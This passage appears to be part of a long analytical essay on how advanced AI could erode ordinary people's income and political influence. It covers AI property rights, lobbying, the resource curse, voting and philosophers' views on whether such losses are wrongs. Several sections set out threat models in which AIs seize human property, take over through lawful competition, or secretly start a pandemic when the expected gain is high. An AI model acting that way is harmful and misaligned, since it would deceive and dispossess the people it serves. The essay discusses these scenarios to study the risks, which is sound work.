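
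The example assumes a fixed supply of energy, but at present the supply can grow, and Restrepo expects AI to help produce more. Trammell and Patel see few signs that the share of income going to natural resources, now 5 per cent, is about to rise, and think it may stay low for a long time. But they think it would presumably approach 100 per cent if the world filled up with solar panels and robot factories. Millidge suggests that AIs may find it easier to expand into new territory than to fight people over old resources, though he expects building enough infrastructure in space to take centuries. The squeeze therefore looks like a danger that would come late for energy as a whole, but it could come much earlier for particular land, water or power lines, which no one can quickly add to.

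The outcome for any one person depends on what she owns. The Montana landowner collects the $4,600, while the tenant rancher and the people who buy his beef pay it. If Ana holds shares in AI firms, her dividends may rise along with the price of food, but nothing guarantees they will rise as fast. Unlike a fixed income in dollars, a right to a certain amount of energy or housing would protect her directly.

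### Whether AIs would go on honouring what people own

Ana's shares are worth something only while those who run the economy treat them as hers. An AI that keeps every rule does this by definition. It is less clear whether real AIs would keep respecting her ownership once they could easily stop, and most arguments that they would are based on incentives.

The lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that current law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other even though both would be better off at peace. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Attacking earns an extra point whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1 point each instead of 3.

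Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. Humans and AIs could then get into the habit of making small, mutually beneficial trades, which a war would end. Suppose this trade is worth 2 points to each side, raising the value of peace from 3 to 5. A surprise attack is worth 4, so neither side gains by striking first if it expects the other to hold back. A side that expects an attack should still strike, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

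In this example, peace lasts only while trade is worth more than one point to the AIs. This is a problem if people have only their labour to sell, because an AI that can get a ledger balanced for 3 cents gains almost nothing from hiring Ana. A reader of a LessWrong post on *AI rights for human safety* asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. A reply on the article's behalf said that much depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. It also mentioned cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards work that machines haven't made cheaper. Both points weaken as AI becomes able to do that work too.

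#### The fear of being next

Assadi's argument doesn't depend on AIs wanting anything that people make. He explained it to Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026. All the property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide it among themselves. They don't, he argues, largely because everyone else would then fear being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. His historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80 per cent.

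He thinks AIs would reason the same way if there were several kinds with different abilities. Suppose people are the least capable, followed by types A, B and C in rising order. Type A can see that type C will one day make it useless too, leaving it with only its savings. A rule that lets the strong take from the useless would then apply to type A. Even if type C had nothing to fear, it would need the other types' work, and they might strike or demand higher pay if it robbed people.

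Filan replied that AIs could instead take only from those who produce nothing and leave alone everyone who still works, and that type A might accept this. The strongest AIs also have a temptation that human conquerors lack, because they could run copies of themselves on the computers they took from other AIs. Assadi answered that weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their hardware before it was taken, and that an economy will always have simple jobs that suit small, cheap models. Neither could say whether valuable computers would be easy to wreck.

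Filan also said that hardly anyone gives up pork for fear that AIs will treat people the way people treat animals. Assadi thinks this case is different because pigs can't understand or keep a rule against killing, while people and AIs would have lived under the same property law for decades. He added that AIs will always know that better AIs are coming, while most people have never had to think about a successor. He compared people to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who may never understand how Amazon works but doesn't have his goods seized by Amazon.

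American history supports Assadi's argument less than he suggests. He describes how Thomas Jefferson wanted to press Native American tribes to take up modern farming and hand over most of their land in return for tools and training, while Andrew Jackson broke the government's agreements and took the land. Assadi calls Jackson's policy irrational because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States. But settlers' own titles stayed secure and the American economy kept growing, so seizing one group's property doesn't have to frighten everyone else if it is clear who belongs to that group. Assadi accepts that Jefferson's plan made economic sense, though he doesn't call it just. By his account, the tribes would have needed perhaps a tenth of their land. AIs that reasoned like Jefferson could leave people alive and farming, but with much less land.

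Filan also worried that one theft could set off others. If each AI had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, then with 139 AIs the chance of at least one seizure would be just over 50 per cent. Once one AI had seized property, the rest would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and hoped that AIs would police one another to protect the system.

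He put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He worries most about a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the world economy. It would need nobody else, so the fear of having its own property seized next would not restrain it.

#### Keeping rules because it pays

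An AI that respects property only because theft is risky will look for safe ways to steal. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay that also favours legal rights, uses the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can openly buy or make paperclips, and stealing would put it at risk of being shut down. A critic replied beneath the essay that the same AI might still secretly start a pandemic if that left it with more of the world. Suppose a crime would double the AI's wealth but carried a 40 per cent chance of being caught and losing everything. On average the AI would end up with 1.2 times what it started with, so it would go ahead unless it was averse to risk. Better detection helps, but the critic's deeper point was that human societies rely heavily on people's wish to fit in, not only on their calculations, and AIs may lack that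 wish.

Rights for AIs also make the dilution of human wealth more likely. Assadi expects AIs to eventually hold most property whatever the law is, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings. But if AIs own themselves, people can't own the most productive asset of the new economy. Ana's shares might be safer in such a world, but they would probably be a smaller part of its total wealth.

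The companies that build AIs would also have less to gain, since few firms would pay to train an AI that could quit and keep its wages. Filan had already raised this with Salib in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). Assadi answers partly that firms would train AIs to hand their wages back willingly, but Filan noted that anyone who could reliably do that would hardly need the property rights to stay safe. Assadi also suggested letting the company keep a stake in each AI's earnings. That would give the company's shareholders a claim on what AIs earn, but the poorer half of American households owns 1 per cent of the stock.

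## Following lost income into lost political influence

Ana's shares, savings and pension are only as safe as the law makes them, and politicians write the law. Her vote gives them one reason to care what she thinks, and it doesn't depend on her income. But Kulveit and colleagues think governments and markets serve people like her mainly because they work, pay tax and spend money. If AI took over the work, that reason would weaken.

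### Why governments and markets have needed people

The historian Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that states became more responsive to their people because rulers needed their taxes and military service. A government that wants skilled workers pays for schools, and one that wants a willing army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to dictators, who need police to follow their orders. Officers drawn from the same population as the protesters sometimes refuse.

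No Set Gauge makes a similar argument about weapons, drawing on *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so a small armed elite could rule everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large groups, and rulers then needed those groups. Armoured knights concentrated power again, until mass-produced firearms made big armies decisive. Most modern democratic institutions date from the age of firearms, but literacy and industry were spreading at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the weapons mattered.

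Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy, and that pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of its income for over a century.

A government could stop needing a worker's taxes without losing much revenue. Suppose a US employer replaces a bookkeeping clerk on the median wage of $50,670 with AI work at $5 an hour. The clerk brought in about $7,750 a year in payroll taxes and, if she was single with no other income, roughly $3,900 in income tax. A year of AI work costs $10,400, so the employer's profit rises by about $44,000, and at 21 per cent it pays some $9,300 more in corporation tax. The AI-run firm that supplies the work pays another $1,300. The federal government now gets about $10,600 instead of $11,700, all of it from companies. It also no longer recovers the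 money it spends on better schooling for people like the clerk through the tax they pay.

Wages could rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies this share is above the level at which wages would be highest, so technology that lowered it would raise pay. Its model doesn't cover politics, but the paper warns that democratic stability could suffer if workers own little of the capital.

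### How money could turn into rules

Lost income could also affect politics through a feedback loop. Firms like Ana's rival take over more work, earn more and spend some of the profit on lobbying, campaign donations and media. Politicians then, for example, cut the tax on data centres or drop a rule that a person must sign off company accounts. This lowers the firms' costs, so they win more business and have more to spend the next year. None of this requires breaking the law or deceiving anyone. Politicians might favour these firms even without lobbying, because local prosperity depends on them.

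AI companies already spend money on political influence. Leading the Future, a US political fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *The Closing Window* (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders believe in the technology and stand to gain from it. It also cites an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. If the site hid its funding, that is closer to deceit than to lawful lobbying.

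AI could also make political spending more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI can out-argue expert debaters, and *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns are using more AI-generated content without disclosing it. Neither finding shows that AI has changed a law or an election result.

The strength of the loop depends on what political spending buys. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated in 2009 that companies lobbying for a US tax break on foreign profits saved $220 for every dollar they spent. They studied a successful campaign, so the typical return is surely much lower. A 2009 study of 98 policy issues in Washington by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found only a weak link between a side's resources and whether it won, largely because existing rules are hard to change.

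That would protect people if AI-run firms needed new laws to get ahead. But Kulveit and colleagues note that minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions already add to the cost of human labour, while few equivalent rules apply to AI work. Firms that replace people could therefore do well just by blocking change. Conflicts of interest between these firms should slow the loop somewhat. For example, an AI-run accountancy firm and the utility that sells it electricity want different energy rules.

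Replacing lost wages with government payments doesn't necessarily break the loop. If Ana lived on such a payment, she would depend on the government more than it depended on her. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who have lost their influence over the economy then have to rely entirely on their influence over the state.

### What happened in countries that live on oil

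Some governments already get much of their money from something other than their citizens' work. David Ricardo wrote in 1817 that Spain and Portugal, which owned rich gold and silver mines, were among the poorest countries in Europe. Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, traces the modern form of the idea to scholars of the Middle East who, from the 1970s, studied "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI would have a similar effect everywhere. Governments would tax AI companies and have little reason to pay for schools, roads or a safety net.

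The size of the revenue can't determine the outcome. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue, and mining about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. Norway is one of the world's richest and most stable democracies. In the Congo, which has also suffered decades of war, nearly three quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

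Drago and Laine quote a more informative comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same argument about AI revenue but claims that most people in Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which the figures for Oman contradict.

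Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how threatened the rulers felt. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion, and public services helped win people over. If unrest makes rulers with oil money generous, AI policing could matter as much as AI tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI policing to let governments predict and stop protests before the protests put any pressure on rulers.

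Researchers disagree about whether oil generally harms democracy. In 2001 Ross found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule across 113 countries. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found no such effect. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that oil may harm democracy only in certain places or periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada industrialised with the help of resource money and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

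Research on oil discoveries offers some encouragement to rich democracies. Drago and Laine report that a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Before it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an active press, as the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden has noted. Its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant.

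Norway also had to control Statoil, the state oil company, as it grew rich on the oil. Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, describes heavy government involvement in production and a tax system that guarantees the state a large income. In a study from PESD, a Stanford energy research programme, Thurber and Istad call the history messy but find that the government was strong enough to rein in Statoil at a few key moments. In 1985, for example, the state took over much of Statoil's share of the oilfields, partly because politicians feared that the company's cash would make it too powerful.

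Norway's government stopped oil money from shaping the rules, but AI might be harder to control. An oil company can't move an oilfield to a country with lower taxes, whereas an AI company can build its next data centre there. Norway also still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil, including its workers. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because it could replace the officials and soldiers that even an oil state needs.

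Qatar and the United Arab Emirates may come closest to having economies that hardly depend on their citizens' labor. Foreigners do most of the work there, and the citizens, a small minority, live comfortably with little say in government. But the rulers are people who still want the citizens' loyalty.

### How much the vote protects people without work

People who lose income to AI keep their right to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company for AI agents to act through, and responds to the worry that such companies would speed up disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls this hope delusional, because democratic oversight does nothing even now to reverse the inequality that private economic power creates. The claim that it does nothing is too strong, since taxes and benefits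 in rich countries reduce income inequality among people of working age by about a quarter on average.

Still, votes don't give everyone equal influence. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 US issues. They found that the average citizen's views had almost no effect once they accounted for what rich people and business groups wanted. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the data in 2017 and found that rich and middle-income people agreed on about 90 per cent of the issues. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time. So ordinary Americans often get what they want, but partly because richer people want it too. If the richest no longer needed anyone's work, they might agree with everyone else less often.

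A toy formula shows what the vote would have to do. Say that the chance of a rule going the people's way is

*v* + (1 − *v*) × *h*

where *v* is how much votes count compared with money, from 0 to 1, and *h* is the share of political money that comes from ordinary people. If votes and money count equally, a fall in *h* from 50 to 10 per cent lowers the chance from 75 to 55 per cent. If votes count for only a tenth, it falls from 55 to 19 per cent. The vote sets a minimum that lost income can't reduce, so the crux is whether *v* stays high. It would fall if political money could change how people vote, or if governments ignored the results. The formula also assumes that ordinary people all vote the same way, which they rarely do.

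Retired people are the best evidence that *v* can be high. Most don't work, but few politicians dare to cut their pensions. In the 2020 US election, 76 per cent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. Andrea Louise Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the US public pension, made older people politically active by giving them money, free time and a shared interest to defend. If she is right, generous payments to people without work could increase their political influence, the opposite of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

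But retired people live in countries that still need workers, and most of those workers have parents and expect to grow old. Pensioners can also say that they paid into the system for decades. People who had never found a job couldn't say that, although they would have many more people on their side, because nearly everyone would be in their position.

### AI that works for citizens

AI could also make it easier for people to take part in politics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of local government meetings, which matter a great deal to residents who don't have time to attend. An AI agent could read the documents, tell a resident that a proposal affects her street and draft her objection. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) adds that agents could draft policy proposals and run campaigns for grassroots groups, but that better agents might also help the rich get more out of courts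 and public services.

No Set Gauge describes another possibility, in which AI agents negotiate deals that people now find too much trouble. Suppose a data centre's cooling fans bother 2,000 households, each of which would pay $300 for quiet, and quieter fans cost $400,000. Together the households would pay $600,000, so everyone could gain. No one will spend weeks collecting money from 2,000 neighbours, but the households' AI agents could arrange the deal in an afternoon.

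AI agents that represent people politically would have to know what those people want. In Anthropic's book exchange, agents did only somewhat better than guessing after a short chat, and political views are more complicated than taste in books. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend AI delegates, but they doubt that giving people more direct control is enough, because that control would leave the state more exposed to whatever shapes public opinion. Cheap agents also give officials no reason to listen. If every household and firm can file a hundred well-argued objections, officials may pay less attention to all of them.

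### Whether anyone would stay in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that governments would lose a reason to serve most citizens but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose control. Some people would still own the capital and could live on the returns, and governments could tax AIs' income at more than 50 per cent. Presidents and company heads would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of a coming disaster, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. The notes therefore consider it more likely that a small number of people would gain extreme power. They guess that everyone losing power while AI does what its operators intend is about ten times less likely than either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its operators intend.

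Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They think AI work will be too fast and complex for people to oversee, and that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. According to the notes, there is no reason why competition would push towards AIs owning capital, since an owner can let her AI make money unsupervised and still keep the earnings.

The notes also give the most convincing version of the paper's case that their author could find. AI companies compete to sell flattering assistants, and people gradually come to think it is fine for AIs to spend resources on purposes of their own. A minority invest carefully and insist on honest AI, but they launch fewer AI companies and their share shrinks. This scenario depends on people's values changing a great deal. *Who's in Charge?* is relevant because it studies how AI assistants can distort users' beliefs and value judgements.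 It warns that teams whose human members defer too much to AI might outcompete people working alone, but it does not measure political influence.

It may make little difference to Ana whether a few people or a few million AIs end up with the power. The distinction matters more for designing protections, because people can be persuaded, sued or voted out.

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out opposition. This is a better criticism of Ishizaki and Sugiyama, whose model of runaway AI explicitly assumes no outside disruption apart from limited resources, than of Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance.

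The notes argue that if the change is gradual, people will understand it better once it has started and can respond then, with powerful AI to help them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should instead pass token taxes before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Money brings influence over the rules, which is a reason to act early. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. A government that relied on AI companies for most of its budget would find it much harder to refuse their demands if they threatened to leave.

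## Deciding whether losing bargaining power is a wrong

A government has to decide whether anyone owes Ana anything before it can decide what to do for her. If her loss is only a misfortune, like a bad harvest, people may help her out of kindness and stop when money gets tight. If somebody has wronged her, or if the rules of the economy are unjust, she has a claim that doesn't depend on kindness.

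Naming a wrongdoer is hard because nobody broke a rule. To test whether something could still be wrong, we can imagine a much bigger loss of influence in which everyone behaves impeccably.

### A takeover by fair trade

Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone for their atoms. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith instead imagines kind, law-abiding people who spend most of their own money on making paperclips, which they stack in their gardens. A neighbour who objects has what Carlsmith calls a meddling preference, a wish about what other people do with things that are properly theirs. Liberals usually tell such neighbours to mind their own business, as they would if the hobby were stamp collecting.

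Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip lovers are cleverer, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else, and that their work makes other people richer and healthier. All their trades are consensual, fully informed and good for both sides. They own more and more of the capital and influence politics openly, and analysts expect them to be more powerful within a few decades than all other groups combined. Carlsmith stipulates that they will always follow the rules and that everyone else will keep private space that is very ample by today's standards. But most of the resources of the future, including other galaxies, will become paperclips.

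He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, because he would much rather the future contained joy, love and understanding. But he doesn't think it would be like murder or robbery. He compares it to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land, not to one country invading the other, and adds that distant galaxies aren't "ours" in any meaningful sense. Losing the race could be terrible without justifying the force that people may use against an invader.

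Carlsmith leaves open how people come to own things, and whether a society may tax rich paperclip lovers to help the many poor people who would rather make staples. He also sets aside the question of why the political system lets the takeover happen. In a footnote, he gives a bleaker example of what minimal liberal rules might permit, a future in which every conscious being dies, loses its property or is outcompeted by lawful means.

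Carlsmith's story is a case of relative disempowerment, because everyone else has plenty. Ana, however, has less than she used to, and it makes no difference to her whether her rival's profits go to paperclips or hospitals. Carlsmith's argument for tolerance is about how people use what they own, and it doesn't settle how much they should be allowed to acquire. The people in his story also trade with full information, which people bargaining through weaker AI agents might not have.

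### The case that nobody wronged her

In 1410, judges faced a case much like Ana's. According to Boston University School of Law's *Legal History*, a database of medieval English law reports, two masters ran a grammar school in Gloucester when another man opened a second one. The two masters had charged 40 or 24 pence a quarter for each child, and could now get only 12. They sued him and lost, and had to pay a penalty for bringing the case.

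One of the judges, William Hankford, said there can be damage without a legal wrong. If my neighbour builds a mill beside mine and my profits fall, I can't sue him, but I can if he stops the water from reaching my mill. Another judge, Robert Hill, said it was virtuous and charitable for a second qualified teacher to come, and a convenience to the people.

The masters' lawyer reasonably answered that the owner of a market could sue someone who set up a rival market that harmed it. Medieval law sometimes treated lost trade as a wrong, if the loser held a recognised privilege. The judges also had narrower grounds for their decision. The masters held their post only temporarily, and Chief Justice William Thirning considered teaching a spiritual matter that didn't belong in his court. The case is therefore weaker support for free competition than Hankford's mill example suggests.

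Later judges accepted that competition can harm someone without being a legal wrong. In *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, an early eighteenth-century case, a man had fired guns to frighten wild ducks away from a pond where his neighbour caught them for sale. Chief Justice Holt allowed the neighbour's claim, but said that opening a rival school and drawing pupils away would not be a legal wrong, despite the damage. In the Mogul Steamship case, which ended in 1891, a league of shipowners had cut prices to drive a competitor out of the tea trade from China. The court rejected the competitor's claim. According to Casebriefs, even severe and selfish competition gives nobody a right to sue unless it involves something like dishonesty or intimidation.

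Legislators have since banned many agreements of that kind between rivals. Ong (2011), in *Competition Law and the Common Law of Unfair Competition*, identifies two main branches of law that regulate trade rivals in common-law countries: competition law and the economic torts, such as persuading someone to break a contract. Both are mostly about how firms compete. Ana's rival doesn't collude, charges more than its costs and waits for her agreements to run out, so neither branch is likely to help her.

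John Stuart Mill gave a moral version of the rule in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive exam benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Mill held that the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared this, and that society should step in only against fraud, treachery or force. He reasoned that mankind does better when people pursue their aims undeterred by such losses.

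Mill thought that trade affects other people and so falls within society's control, and that restrictions on it are wrong only because they don't achieve what people want from them. He didn't rely on a trader's right to be left alone. He also observed that such conflicts of interest often arise from bad social institutions. Someone who agrees with Mill could defend Ana's rival today and change their mind if competition with AI stopped being good for people in general.

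Economists distinguish losses that reach people only through prices from harms like pollution for a similar reason. If every such loss were a wrong, nobody could open a shop or change suppliers without permission from everyone who might lose money. Ana probably took clients from an older bookkeeper when she started. Most people can accept a rule that allows this, because they benefit every day as buyers and lose only now and then as sellers.

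That justification holds only if people gain more as buyers than they lose as sellers. Suppose Rosa, who worked for Ana, used to earn $40,000 a year. AI cuts her wage to $10,000 but also makes goods so much cheaper that she can buy what $35,000 used to buy. She has lost $30,000 as a seller and gained $25,000 as a buyer, so the rule no longer serves her.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that whether people's holdings are just depends on how they got them, not on whether the total gains outweigh the losses. His example starts with any distribution the reader thinks fair, perhaps an equal one. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick saw no injustice in the result, because the fans paid freely and the people who stayed at home still had what they had before. The same argument applies if the bakery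 freely pays an AI-run firm.

Nozick also denied that having only bad options makes a choice involuntary. If Rosa has to choose between a terrible job and hunger, he would ask whether the people who narrowed her options had a right to act as they did, and the bakery had a right to change bookkeepers.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1977 that the people who stayed at home don't really keep what they had, because what people can do with their money depends on how much others have. For example, Rosa's savings could stay the same but no longer be enough to heat her home if much richer firms bid up the price of electricity.

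### The proviso and its baselines

Nozick's argument also requires that the first owners had a right to what they took. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985), points out that buying and selling only transfer existing titles, so the outcome of a market is no more legitimate than the ownership it started with. Even if an AI-run firm paid a fair price for its chips, land and power station, all of these come from things that once belonged to nobody.

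John Locke proposed a test for such first ownership in the seventeenth century, now known as the Lockean proviso. Someone may take an unowned thing if there is enough, and as good, left for others. Locke's example was a man who drinks from a river and leaves everyone else a whole river of the same water. Few farms or mines could pass this test now. Nozick's weaker version requires an owner to leave others no worse off, all things considered, than if the thing had stayed open to everybody. Nozick added that a seller who loses out because someone else starts making the same product doesn't count as worse off in the relevant sense.

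Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, shows how easy Nozick's test is to pass. In his example, someone fences off a public beach, picks up the litter every night and charges a dollar a day. Every visitor would rather pay for the clean beach than have the dirty one free, so the enclosure passes the test, which compares it only with leaving the beach open to all. But someone else might have cleaned the beach for 50 cents, or the visitors might have owned it together and hired a cleaner, and Cohen thinks such alternatives matter too.

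In another of Cohen's examples, two people live off common land until one of them takes all of it. He hires the other for slightly more than she used to grow for herself and keeps most of the extra output. She is no poorer, so she has no complaint under Nozick's test. But she now has to work under his orders, and she might have organised the farm just as well if she had taken the land first.

Rosa's $35,000 (which counts the cheaper goods) looks very different depending on the comparison.

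| What Rosa's position is compared with | What she would have | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A world without private property | $1,000 | $34,000 better off |
| Her own past | $40,000 | $5,000 worse off |
| An equal share of all income | $60,000 | $25,000 worse off |

The AI-run firms behave the same way in all three rows. Whether their success has harmed Rosa depends entirely on which row is right, so each needs an argument to support it.

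Nozick's test uses the first row, where the figure is low because people produce very little when nobody can keep what they plant or build. Almost any modern economy therefore passes. In the second part of *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality* (1986), Cohen points out that people whose labour isn't worth buying might die without a welfare state, and Nozick would see no injustice, because they would have died without private property too.

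That reasoning fits someone too ill to work better than it fits Rosa, who could have fished or farmed if the land had been open to her. If AI left her with less than $1,000, the result would fail even Nozick's test. He accepted that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if the other water holes dried up after he acquired his. He also ruled out owners combining their holdings in a way that pushes people below the baseline. So Nozick could object to absolute disempowerment, though not to relative disempowerment.

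Comparing Rosa with her past matches how a pay cut feels, but it is hard to base a right on that comparison. She earned $40,000 because few people and no machines could do her job more cheaply, and nobody had promised her that this would last. The comparison also doesn't cover a 20-year-old who has never had a wage to lose. Comparing Rosa with a world in which AI never arrived gives a different loss. If wages there had grown by 2 per cent a year, she would be earning almost $49,000 after ten years, and her loss would be nearly $14,000.

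The philosopher Hillel Steiner partly defends the equal share. He holds that people own themselves and have equal claims to natural resources, and he reads Locke's proviso as requiring those equal claims. On Cohen's stricter reading, anyone who takes something must leave others as much as they had before, not just a portion equal to the one taken.

Steiner's principle covers raw resources but not what people make from them. Natural resources account for about 5 per cent of world income, so if average income were $60,000, an equal claim to them would bring Rosa $3,000 a year. That would give her $38,000 in total, still less than before. If land and energy became scarcer and accounted for 20 per cent of income, her claim would bring in $12,000, for a total of $47,000 if nothing else changed. For her to get $60,000, the principle would have to cover the machines as well.

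Cohen argues that even if everyone started with an equal share of the means of production, differences in talent, luck, patience and willingness to take risks would eventually make some people rich enough to hire the others. AI-run firms that reinvested everything and worked more cheaply could pull ahead much faster.

Some philosophers want a stricter baseline than any of these, and others want none. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* compares everyone's position with the closest possible world in which the owner never existed, and concludes that nobody has ever rightfully acquired a natural resource. If so, neither people nor AIs have a good title to the land under a data centre. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* defends the libertarian Jan Narveson's opposite view, that first owners don't have to meet any proviso.

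The same dispute affects Carlsmith's galaxies. If everyone has an equal claim to whatever nobody owns yet, the paperclip lovers would owe the rest of us something for each galaxy they used, even if they had fairly earned the money to get there.

### Depending on someone else's goodwill

Comparing incomes leaves out power. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody can interfere in your choices whenever they like without having to answer for it. A slave whose kind master never interferes with her is still unfree, because the master could do so at any time.

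Suppose one AI-run firm employs Rosa, owns her flat, supplies her electricity and has always treated her well. On Pettit's view she is still unfree if the firm could evict her at will and she has nowhere else to go, and paying her $100,000 a year wouldn't change that. Now suppose she earns $35,000, could get the same from any of 50 employers and has a lease that courts enforce. She is poorer, but no single firm dominates her. So on this view, AI that keeps the rules can still harm her unless the rules also limit what it could do to her.

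It is less clear whether competition itself dominates anyone. When the bakery left Ana, it stopped making her an offer, which isn't the same as interfering with her choices. Pettit argues that markets are compatible with freedom as long as nobody in them gains the power to dominate others. Cohen, by contrast, thinks workers without property lack effective control over their own lives because they can't use land or tools without some owner's permission, even if they can choose which owner to ask.

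*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* replies that people lose this control only in Cohen's unusual case, where one of two people owns everything. That is a fair answer for an economy with millions of employers who need staff, but it gets weaker if AI-run firms own nearly everything and don't need Rosa's work.

Mack (2002), in *Self-Ownership, Marxism, and Egalitarianism*, answers Cohen with a revised proviso that bars owners from using their property in ways that severely disable other people's ability to act on the world, even if the owners never touch those people. A price cut probably passes this test, because Rosa can still work as a bookkeeper, only for less money. Buying up all the land and electricity she needs to live and work might not.

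### When a fair-looking deal is exploitation

A deal can also be wrong because of its terms. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that someone can exploit another person through a trade that both accept and gain from, by taking an unfair share. He defined a fair price as roughly what well-informed people would agree to in a competitive market. When a firm charges the bakery's owner $94 for accounts that cost $40 to prepare, because she doesn't know that a competitor charges $80, it exploits her by this test, even if no court would call the price unconscionable.

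The test doesn't protect Rosa, because the wage that counts as fair falls as her work becomes worth less. If AI can do an hour of her work for 3 cents, the competitive wage is 3 cents an hour, and under this test an employer who pays that isn't exploiting her.

Wertheimer also raised a general puzzle about exploitation. If an employer may refuse to hire Rosa at all, it is hard to see how hiring her on poor terms, which she prefers to no job, could be worse than refusing. Whatever the answer, most of the damage in Ana's story comes from people who have stopped dealing with her, and it makes little sense to say that they exploit her.

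The economist John Roemer avoided this problem in 1982 by looking at whole groups instead of single deals. Very roughly, he counted a group as exploited under capitalism if leaving with an equal share per person of society's productive property would make the group better off and the rest of society worse off. His test uses the same equal-share comparison as the third row of Rosa's table, so anyone who rejects that row will reject the test too.

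### Contests that institutions create

In *Pitting People Against Each Other*, Hussain (2020) objects to some contests even though they are fair. In his main example, a physics department has two junior professors, and each has a 50 per cent chance of a permanent post under either of two sets of rules. Under the first, each gets a post if her own work is good enough. Under the second, only the one with the better work gets a post. Under these rules, each paper that one of them publishes makes the other less likely to get a post, so each has a strong reason to disregard the harm she is doing to her colleague. Hussain thinks the department mistreats them by giving them that reason, even if they remain good friends.

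He objects to contests that people can't easily leave and that decide something like income or health care. He doesn't object to a tennis match, which the players can leave and which decides nothing important. He also denies that scarcity itself sets people against each other. If two people need the only available kidney, a lottery can give it to one of them without a contest, while making them play tennis for it would set them against each other. Citizens, like colleagues, should care whether the others get basic goods, but a labour market that decides who can see a doctor gives them a reason not to care.

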